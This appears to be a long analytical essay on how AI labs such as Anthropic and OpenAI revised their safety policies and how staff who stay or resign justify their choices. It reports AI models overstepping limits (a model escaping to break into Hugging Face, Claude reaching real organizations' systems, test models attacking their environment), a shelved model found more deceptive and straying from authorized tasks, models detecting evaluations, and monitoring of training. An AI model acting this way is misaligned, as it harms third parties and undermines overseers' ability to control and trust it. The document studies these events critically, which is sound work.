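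### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

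On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the next level of models. The safeguards no longer had to stop employees from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if they already had access to the systems handling them. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. The broader standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic narrowed it shortly before having to meet it.

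In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both reasons are versions of the replacement argument, which Anthropic had now written into its safety policy, and neither concerns how dangerous the models are.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic broke no rule, because earlier versions of its policy had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, doubts that any capability level could by itself determine when to pause. He admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and that this was Anthropic's fault. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke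 its commitments.

In return, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and outsiders review them. The reports make the company's reasoning easier to criticize, but a worried employee who could once point to a line where the company had promised to stop may now have to show that a 186-page report is wrong.

The thresholds kept changing after that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new ones for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had extensive access to private data when it reviewed the part about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed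 the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's thresholds

When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". It changed this policy in April 2025, and Fortune reported that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar.

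The change was smaller than it sounds, because "medium" in 2023 described the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" now describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds any. A very capable model with very good safeguards could have passed under either version. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves the company's leaders a lot of discretion.

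On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached Critical, the highest level, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

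OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting its safety framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). On 1 September, 25 days after the first alarm, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

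| Date | Change | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops the "medium risk" limit | Two months before OpenAI said its models were approaching High in biology |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows a security standard | Eight days before its first model under that standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Less than five months before its models may have crossed an early warning threshold |
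| August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its framework | Eleven days after it could not rule out Critical |

Vaughan's account predicts this timing, but we would also expect it from honest people. Both companies wrote their first rules for models that didn't exist yet, and few people read a rule closely until it is about to apply to them. The direction of the changes is more informative. The first three gave the companies more freedom, but in August 2026 OpenAI also tightened its practice. It began running monitors that check every token, or fragment of text, that its most capable models produce in training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power at roughly 20 percent, which a company that was only looking for excuses would be unlikely to accept.

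### Incidents as lessons

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the clearest warning either company had received. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later said, perhaps correctly, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had left them off this model.

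OpenAI then built a test from the incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted an attack in 56 percent of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a real improvement, and OpenAI should learn from its accidents. But NASA's engineers also learned from theirs when they changed the leak test. A company that fixes each fault as it appears can become more confident every time, even though the next accident may come from a fault nobody has thought to test for.

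The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Anthropic had four incidents of its own in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, meaning goals Anthropic didn't intend.

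This resembles the explanation of the burned ring in 1985. The mistake explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it behaved as it did there. Claude may have believed the testers, in which case the reassuring explanation would be right.

Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). The company's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, had found three incidents. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search turned up nothing else as bad. This counts against drift, though Anthropic found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization.

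### Was the risk really low?

Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is evidence against the strong form of the prediction, because a company whose staff were talking themselves into thinking AI was safe would presumably have left the rating alone. But it fits the weak form rather well, because Anthropic admitted that the danger had grown and carried on, so it now accepts a level of risk one step higher.

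Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or how it trained its models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

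If METR is right, people are safe mostly because the models can't yet do enough damage, and Anthropic spends billions of dollars making them more capable. An employee who reads only that METR agreed with the rating might be reassured for the wrong reason. Giving a much stronger model the same rating would require a different justification, and METR doubts that Anthropic has one.

One step in Anthropic's argument is especially close to NASA's. Anthropic reasons that its experience with earlier models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, much as NASA relied on earlier shuttle flights that had returned safely with damaged rings. Past experience is evidence, and Anthropic combines it with evidence from training and testing. But it is much weaker evidence when the new model differs from the old ones in a relevant way, and one limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities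 might change suddenly as models grow.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. METR (2026) had also criticized the previous report in May, saying that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. So more than once, Anthropic's rating has been plausible but its argument inadequate, and a company could easily become comfortable with that.

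### Does careful operation make the risk small?

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He accepts that no one can reduce the risks to zero, but thinks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He agrees that careless developers can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doubts that safeguards will do the same for AI much more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's best practices still "woefully inadequate" for such AI. He thinks Amodei has to believe otherwise, because racing towards it while setting a good example makes sense only if he does.

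They disagree about what kind of problem AI safety is. An airline can make flying very safe by being careful, because engineers understand why planes crash. If nobody yet knows how to control an AI that is far smarter than its makers, a careful company may make fewer mistakes than a careless one and still cause the same disaster. Neither man can prove his view from present models, which can break into other companies but can't yet take over the world.

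Amodei's view also makes drift harder to notice. If the risk depends on how well a company operates, every incident has an operational cause, such as a wrong setting or a missing monitor, and the company can fix it and continue. An engineer who thinks this way could see ten incidents in a row without counting them as evidence against the whole project. To avoid this, she would have to say in advance how many incidents, or how serious an incident, would convince her that careful operation was not enough.

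Amodei does at least want outside checks. In the same essay, he calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These proposals suggest that he does not completely trust his company's own judgement.

### When a standard held

The best evidence against drift is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the Astra model that it had called Critical. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved the model, which was due out in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who runs safety at OpenAI, said that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

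OpenAI compared the model with a standard and stopped, although it could easily have explained these results away. Its competitor Anthropic had insisted in August that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, and both companies were expected to sell shares to the public (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). An engineer in that position could have said that the tests were artificial, or that the model was only slightly worse than the last one.

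It is less clear how much OpenAI lost by this. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay may have been only a few weeks. Customers also dislike models that deceive them and exceed their instructions, so OpenAI might have made the same decision for commercial reasons alone. A harder test of the standard would be a model that customers loved and that failed only an evaluation for some future danger.

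NASA, too, often enforced its standards. It postponed Challenger's last launch several times, once because of trouble with a hatch. Its staff were strict about the problems they still regarded as faults, but they had stopped regarding damaged O-rings as one. By shelving the model, OpenAI showed that it will hold back a release because of deception, but it may have become used to some other fault.

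Amodei points to Anthropic's delay of its model Mythos and to the company's very strict filters on questions about biology, both of which he says were costly. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic has made real sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

### How an honest revision would differ

A lab would be foolish never to change its rules. If researchers found that a test for deception was measuring confusion instead, they would be right to replace it, even if the replacement let more models pass. Such changes should be judged by how the lab makes them.

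A company that revises its safety standard honestly can give a reason that concerns the danger itself, such as that the old test measured the wrong thing. If its reason is that rivals have no such test, it is choosing to take a risk that it still believes exists. That may justify continuing, but the company should then admit that it is accepting more risk, and should not call the new rule equally safe. Anthropic was fairly open about this in February 2026, when it knowingly lowered its standard and explained why. Its retreat therefore looks less like the drift Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers didn't think they were lowering a standard.

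Drift is more likely in smaller changes that get no press coverage. To catch these, a lab could score every new model under both the old rules and the new ones and publish both results, so that anyone can see when a model passes only because the rules changed. The lab should also compare each new model with the first version of the standard as well as the latest, since the deception rate in the earlier example never looks alarming when compared only with the previous rate.

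It would also help if labs settled changes to their safety standards well before a model's release depended on them. In May 2025 Anthropic's staff almost certainly knew which model the narrower security standard would apply to. If they had made the same change a year earlier, they would have had less reason to want a particular answer. Sometimes a lab learns that a rule is bad only when it tries to apply it, and in those cases people outside the lab should decide whether to delay the model.

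A lab could say now which result would make it stop. Anthropic's rating has moved from "very low" to "low". If Anthropic decides what "moderate" would mean only after a report reaches that rating, its staff will be making the decision when the model is already finished.

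## How do those who stay and those who leave explain themselves?

Outsiders can learn little from changes to a lab's safety policy about how individual employees reconcile the work with their own fears. A few employees have explained themselves in public, usually when joining or quitting a lab. Outsiders can check these statements against the patterns expected from research on other industries.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

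In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay about his decision to work for Anthropic. He was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, after nearly seven years. He spends more of the essay on objections to the job than on its attractions.

Carlsmith gives the technology a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He also thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he knew of, which comes down to getting lucky or getting AIs that are not yet superintelligent to solve the problem for us. Working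 through the details made him more pessimistic, because people would have little experience with those AIs and would struggle to check their work, and some of the AIs might be secretly working against their makers.

He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence yet. But that world doesn't exist, and he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone. So he justifies taking the job by considering what one more worried person can usefully do while the race continues.

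He then argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the newest models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour, set an example in testing and speak to governments with authority. He thinks this outweighs the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He thinks his own work there could be good even if he is wrong about the company. He would help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which suits his background. He would also see first-hand what he had written about from a distance, and he could leave if it went badly.

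The argument that Anthropic does more good than harm is probably the weakest step, because some of the good things a lab could do would cost it a lot of money. Carlsmith says he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

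He also raises the objection that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. He gives it some weight but concludes that the work is still worth trying.

Carlsmith admits the danger is serious and defends the work by its purpose, as staff were predicted to do. He compares his company both with careless rivals and with not building the technology, though the prediction was that staff would hardly ever make the second comparison. He says it would be better if everyone could agree to hold back. In a footnote, he warns that people can also use the race as a bad excuse, for instance because they want to be part of the action.

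He had published many of his core views before he joined Anthropic, so we can't conclude that working there made him less alarmed. A safety mission should attract people like him, who think that the danger is great and that a careful lab should carry on.

### What he feared the job would do to him

Carlsmith worried about the shares, which he decided to accept for now, and about what he would come to believe and feel able to say.

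He expected Anthropic to be something of an echo chamber, and wrote that "people in general are quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the opinions around them. He planned to keep in touch with people who see AI differently, but he wouldn't promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something true from them. That is reasonable, but if he feels calmer in two years, even he will find it hard to tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from spending every day with his colleagues.

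Carlsmith's essay is at least a dated record of what he thought before he started. Most employees have no such record, and their memory of what they used to believe may shift along with their beliefs. But the essay is a poor guide to those employees, since Carlsmith was, by his own impression, substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or staff member at Anthropic.

He settled the rules on public writing before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, and he can write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He recognized that informal pressure could still affect him and that he might be too busy to write. He promised to keep the company's communications staff informally updated about his writing on AI, and he showed them the essay before it came out. If he can't do the public writing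 he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

This partly matches Benjamin Todd's advice to write down in advance what would make one reconsider. Carlsmith also says that if he concludes the job was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. But he is more specific about his freedom to write than about what Anthropic would have to do to make him leave. He thought that if he left, it would most likely be for better work elsewhere. About three months later, the company dropped its promise to pause, an event that a more specific condition might have covered.

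### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Most people who had quit labs with a public warning had worked on safety or policy, but Coxon's job was to make the models more capable.

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces all seven of Coxon's posts. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He expected AI systems to become able to hack anything and to acquire real power and resources. He said the people building them sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound sensible, but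 that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

He then explained why he thinks they keep building it. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build it first despite the risk.

His description of OpenAI resembles Leo Gao's, in which most staff have never thought hard about extinction. His description of Anthropic is close to the weak form of the prediction, and in it staff justify their work with the replacement argument. He doesn't say that people at either company have studied the danger and convinced themselves it is small.

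Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, but his knowledge of it was a few months old. He had left before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, which presumably made people at OpenAI talk about the danger more. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". One chief scientist's view doesn't refute a claim about "many" of his colleagues. But OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra nine days before Pachocki wrote this, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). So the leaders of the two companies may be more alike than Coxon's contrast suggests, since both say they take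 the stakes seriously and are still building.

In the rest of the thread, Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, a workplace chat program. He thought trying to solve alignment at top speed would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. He was still hopeful about cooperation because he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American labs more likely, though he said preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

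He ended by asking lab researchers whether they should keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. He evidently thought some of his colleagues were using "it's happening anyway" to avoid making such demands.

### What Coxon gave up, and what he had seen

The next day Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to go public. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but those would probably lose value if governments restrained the whole industry, as he wanted.

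Few people would give up a stake in one of the world's most valuable companies to support a claim they think is false, so his sacrifice is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right. It may also have given him a new reason to believe the warning, because a person who has given up a fortune would find it painful to conclude that the sacrifice was unnecessary.

In the same interview, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. Huamani (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nothing Coxon said he had witnessed contradicts that. His charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly therefore rests mainly on its decision to take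 part in the race, which was already public.

He said he finally quit because of this pressure and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. He called it "just a daily fact" of working with the models that they detect when someone is testing them and reason about it.

He also told Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this could help justify pushing ahead. This is the most direct testimony from inside a lab supporting the prediction that staff will exaggerate how bad their rivals are. Coxon was in a good position to judge OpenAI, since he had worked there until a few months earlier, but he presumably knew no more about China than his colleagues did. He also hedged the remark heavily, and he can't have thought the fear of OpenAI was baseless, since he had just called the company irresponsible.

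### The colleagues who agreed with him

Several people who still worked at Anthropic replied publicly that Coxon was largely right, whereas companies usually dispute or ignore what a departing critic says.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Hubinger repeated a personal estimate that the chance of this happening within the next decade is more than 10 percent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

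Hubinger's estimate is high, but not wildly different from what outsiders have said. Nolan recalls a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control. Hubinger puts the chance higher and expects the catastrophe sooner, so in this one case working at a lab doesn't seem to have made someone unusually calm.

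The fullest reply came from Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and wrote in a personal capacity. He says developers continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies that would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Someone rationalizing on the industry's behalf would probably not have mentioned the commercial incentives.

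Marks also admits that developers can nudge their systems towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably makes an AI want what its makers want. He writes that "insofar as there is a plan", it is to make AIs good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align the current ones. Ten months earlier, Carlsmith had called this same hope nowhere near good enough.

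Marks mentions money and the race when discussing developers in general, but not when giving a personal reason for staying. That reason is the hope that safety research at Anthropic will make the worst outcomes less likely. This accurately describes a safety researcher's job, so the omission is not suspicious. But it doesn't show how colleagues who build the capabilities would explain themselves, and they have said much less.

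Marks also claims that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If so, this counts against the idea that people worry less the longer they stay and the more shares they own. But Marks offers no figures, and senior staff may just talk about the danger more, since warning the public has become part of a leader's role at Anthropic. And if the most worried people are also the most powerful, it is harder for them to say that stopping is someone else's responsibility.

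### The same danger, different conclusions

According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei had published his essay on pacing the day before. By then he was describing the danger in much the same terms as Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company where Amodei was chief executive.

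| Person | Judgement of danger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | A double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future | Join Anthropic, and support worldwide limits on building superintelligence |
| Hubinger | More than 10 percent for extinction within a decade | Stay and work on alignment, for which there is no adequate plan yet |
| Marks | Extinction is possible within the next few years | Stay in safety research, and slow down together |
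| Amodei | Agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees | Keep building, and slow down by agreement |
| Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Leave, and seek agreements and perhaps a temporary ban |

paddo's post argues that the two men agree only about the diagnosis. Coxon thought the world might need to ban improvements in capabilities for a while, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon objected to a private company deciding to enter the most dangerous stage, but under Amodei's essay Anthropic would still be setting its own pace, at least until others agreed to limits. paddo concludes that the real dispute is about who gets to "hold the wheel", and that agreeing with Coxon cost Amodei nothing.

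That seems half right. Amodei could praise a popular critic and agree with them without changing any of his plans. But paddo overstates the gap between Amodei and Coxon. Coxon also welcomed agreements between American labs, and Amodei also wanted governments to limit the speed of development. They differ most about what a person should do before any such agreement exists. Amodei thinks a careful company should stay at the front, while Coxon thinks this reasoning keeps everyone racing.

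Their disagreement fits the distinction between judging the danger and judging whether the work is acceptable. Nobody in the table says the work is safe. Those who stayed defend it by pointing to what they hope to prevent, as the weapons scientists at Livermore did. Most of them also look to governments or to a deal between companies to end the race. This second pattern was also predicted, but they would give the same answer if they had simply recognized that no single company can end a race by itself.

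None of them fits the prediction that staff will dismiss critics as naive or extreme. They endorsed Coxon, though they could have pointed out that he had only just arrived or that he had never worked on safety. Their response to a critic who accuses their own team of a particular mistake would be more revealing.

### Leaving one lab, or leaving the race

Some earlier leavers blamed their employer, and others blamed the competition between companies. What they did next tended to match.

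Dario Amodei belongs to the first group. He led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and has said he left because he no longer trusted the company's leaders to be sincere, not because of a technical disagreement. He told an interviewer that if you work for someone who isn't honest and doesn't truly want to make the world better, you are just contributing to "something bad" (The Decoder). On this view, the natural solution is a company with sincere leaders, and Amodei went on to found Anthropic.

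Jan Leike drew a similar conclusion. He co-led the OpenAI team that was supposed to work out how to control superintelligent AI, and he resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had joined because he thought OpenAI was the best place in the world for his research, but he said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time before reaching breaking point. He went to Anthropic the same month.

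Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, after two years, and did not join another lab. He said he had arrived with substantial hope that the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to building artificial general intelligence, but gradually lost trust in its leaders. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI, although he expected his refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that had already vested. His sacrifice was probably harder than Coxon's, because he thought of the shares he was giving up as his.

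Steven Adler, who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of safety work, put more of the blame on the race between labs. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He argued that even if one lab wanted to be careful, others could cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up. He also said he would miss many parts of the job.

Like Leike, Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. He did so partly because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, according to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. After a few months he decided that no company could currently be trusted with AI that does a wide range of tasks better than people. Leike and Coxon agree that Anthropic takes safety more seriously than OpenAI. Leike found this a good enough reason to work there, but Coxon eventually did not.

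Leike and Kokotajlo seem to have stayed because they hoped their company would improve or would listen to them. Neither describes having once thought the work was safe. Kokotajlo's hope is particularly hard to test because he expected the lab to become more responsible as the danger grew. An employee who expects this can take each disappointing year as a sign that the danger has not yet grown enough, and could hold that view in good faith until very late.

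### Pressure that Sharma noticed in himself

Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, comes closest to describing the gradual pressure that Ashforth and Anand wrote about. He joined in 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025. According to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, he worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users.

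In a farewell letter to colleagues, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said that people at Anthropic constantly face pressure "to set aside what matters most" (Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). He said he had seen this in the organization, in society more widely and, unusually for someone resigning in protest, in himself.

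But the letter doesn't describe any decision in which this happened, and Landymore calls it "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma also said the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, so readers can't tell how much of his unease was about Anthropic. Someone could make nearly the same complaint about a hospital or a university. The letter is weak evidence that standards at Anthropic were slipping, and slightly better evidence that at least one senior person there felt pressure he didn't like.

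### Leaving without a quarrel

People who leave on good terms have less reason to make their old employer look bad. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that modern AI builds on, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton's case is also unusual because he describes a change in his judgement of the danger. For most of his career he believed that general AI was decades away, so he could do the work without thinking that he was bringing a disaster close. He later shortened that estimate. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. His account is closer to the strong form than anything the other leavers describe, but his earlier belief looks more like an honest mistake about speed than rationalization, since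 many researchers outside the companies made the same mistake.

Hinton also told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He apparently found this argument comforting without quite believing that it excused him.

Others reject the warnings altogether. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lacked basic abilities that even a cat has, such as understanding the physical world and planning. These were scientific reasons that anyone could check, though the argument is harder to make now. He left Meta to start a company that is developing an alternative to language models, which gives him a reason to think they are a dead end, but he had held his view for too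 long for his new job to explain it.

LeCun has worked on AI for years, does not believe the warnings, and says so openly. If many quieter people at the labs agree with him, the public statements of 2026 would not show it.

### How far to trust these witnesses

Coxon's critics complained mostly about the lack of evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, pointed out that Coxon published no emails or screenshots and gave no example of a leader who ignored a warning sign. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said Coxon wasn't really blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no private information about what they had done. Forlini also complained that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. That complaint is less fair, since Coxon had mentioned pacing agreements and a temporary ban, though not in detail.

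The lack of documents weakens some of his claims more than others. If he had accused Anthropic of faking a safety test, we would want to see the test. But his main claim was about what the people building AI believe and why they carry on, and the best evidence for that is probably what those people say. Three of his colleagues then said much the same. They may have thought so for a long time and spoken only after someone else had.

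He told Axios that he spent four months at Anthropic, but paddo notes that one news outlet had him joining in July and that some critics put his stay at six weeks. Even four months is little time to learn how several thousand people think. His remark about paranoia is worth taking seriously, because a newcomer may notice odd habits of thought that others have stopped seeing. But he can't tell us whether anyone there had changed over the years.

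The size of his audience doesn't show whether his warning is true. The first post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg thinks the timing was right because the public had already turned against data centres. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how a claim can come to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen whether a warning is true or false.

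People who leave also have their own conduct to justify. Coxon spent three years making models more capable, which by his own account was dangerous. Someone in that position might find it easier to believe that he left as soon as he understood the situation than that he understood it for years and stayed. His memory of what he believed while he worked at the lab could change to fit his decision to leave. Carlsmith's essay is more useful in this respect than any resignation letter because he wrote it before he knew how the job would turn out.

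People who stay face different constraints on what they can say. Carlsmith needs permission to write about his own work. Marks wrote that the reply was not on behalf of Anthropic, but Marks still works there. Former employees aren't always free to speak either. OpenAI used to make departing staff promise not to criticize it, and Carlsmith mentions secret agreements of this kind among past complaints about Anthropic.

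At Anthropic, however, employees can say that AI might kill everyone without breaking a taboo, because the chief executive says something similar. Some critics think the labs even benefit from such talk, since it makes their products sound powerful. A new warning about extinction from an Anthropic employee is therefore weak evidence of independent thinking. Hubinger and Marks took a bigger risk when they wrote, while the company was preparing to go public, that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems. Saying that Anthropic should stop building would have been riskier still, and neither of them said that.

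The largest problem with this evidence is that so few people have spoken. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety, at a company of more than 5,000 people. Axios says its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the big labs, who sounded increasingly "spooked", but people who talk to reporters about AI risk aren't a random sample either.

This could be misleading. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees who are worried and 4,000 who are not. If 2 percent of the worried employees speak publicly and only 0.1 percent of the others do, the public hears from 20 worried employees and 4 others. More than 80 percent of the employees it hears from are worried, compared with 20 percent of the staff.

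Public explanations for staying could also be biased the other way. Worried employees who have found an argument that satisfies them can post it under their own names. An equally worried colleague who has no such argument, and stays because she has a mortgage and likes her team, has very little to gain from saying so in public.

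## How can a rationalization be told from a good argument?

An employee who publicly explains why she stays at a lab usually gives an argument, and owning $10 million of the company's shares doesn't make that argument wrong. If she says her lab tests its models more thoroughly than its rivals do, we have to compare the tests. Her shares would help to explain a mistake only if we found that she had made one.

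Critics of the labs have motives too. A researcher whose nonprofit raises money by warning about extinction would find it awkward to conclude that the danger is small. A writer known for distrusting technology companies has readers who expect further criticism of them, and someone whose friends all disapprove of lab work could lose some of them by changing her mind. If having a motive made people wrong, the labs' defenders and critics would all be wrong, even when they contradict each other.

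### When the origin of a belief matters

A motive can still affect how far we should trust someone. Smyth, who writes about attempts to discredit beliefs by explaining their origins, imagines having selfish reasons for telling a friend that "meekness and humility will take you far in this company." The advice might be true, but the friend has no reason to believe it. Similarly, learning that an engineer owns shares in her lab should make us rely less on her word, but any test results she shows us are as strong evidence as before.

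How much a belief's origin matters depends on what other evidence there is. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2021) discusses the theory that people believe in gods because their minds are too quick to detect invisible agents. The origin of that belief would be irrelevant if we had conclusive evidence that God exists, but the author thinks we don't. The replacement argument is similar. Nobody can check what the world would be like without Anthropic, so its staff's judgement is a large part of the evidence, and it matters how they formed that judgement.

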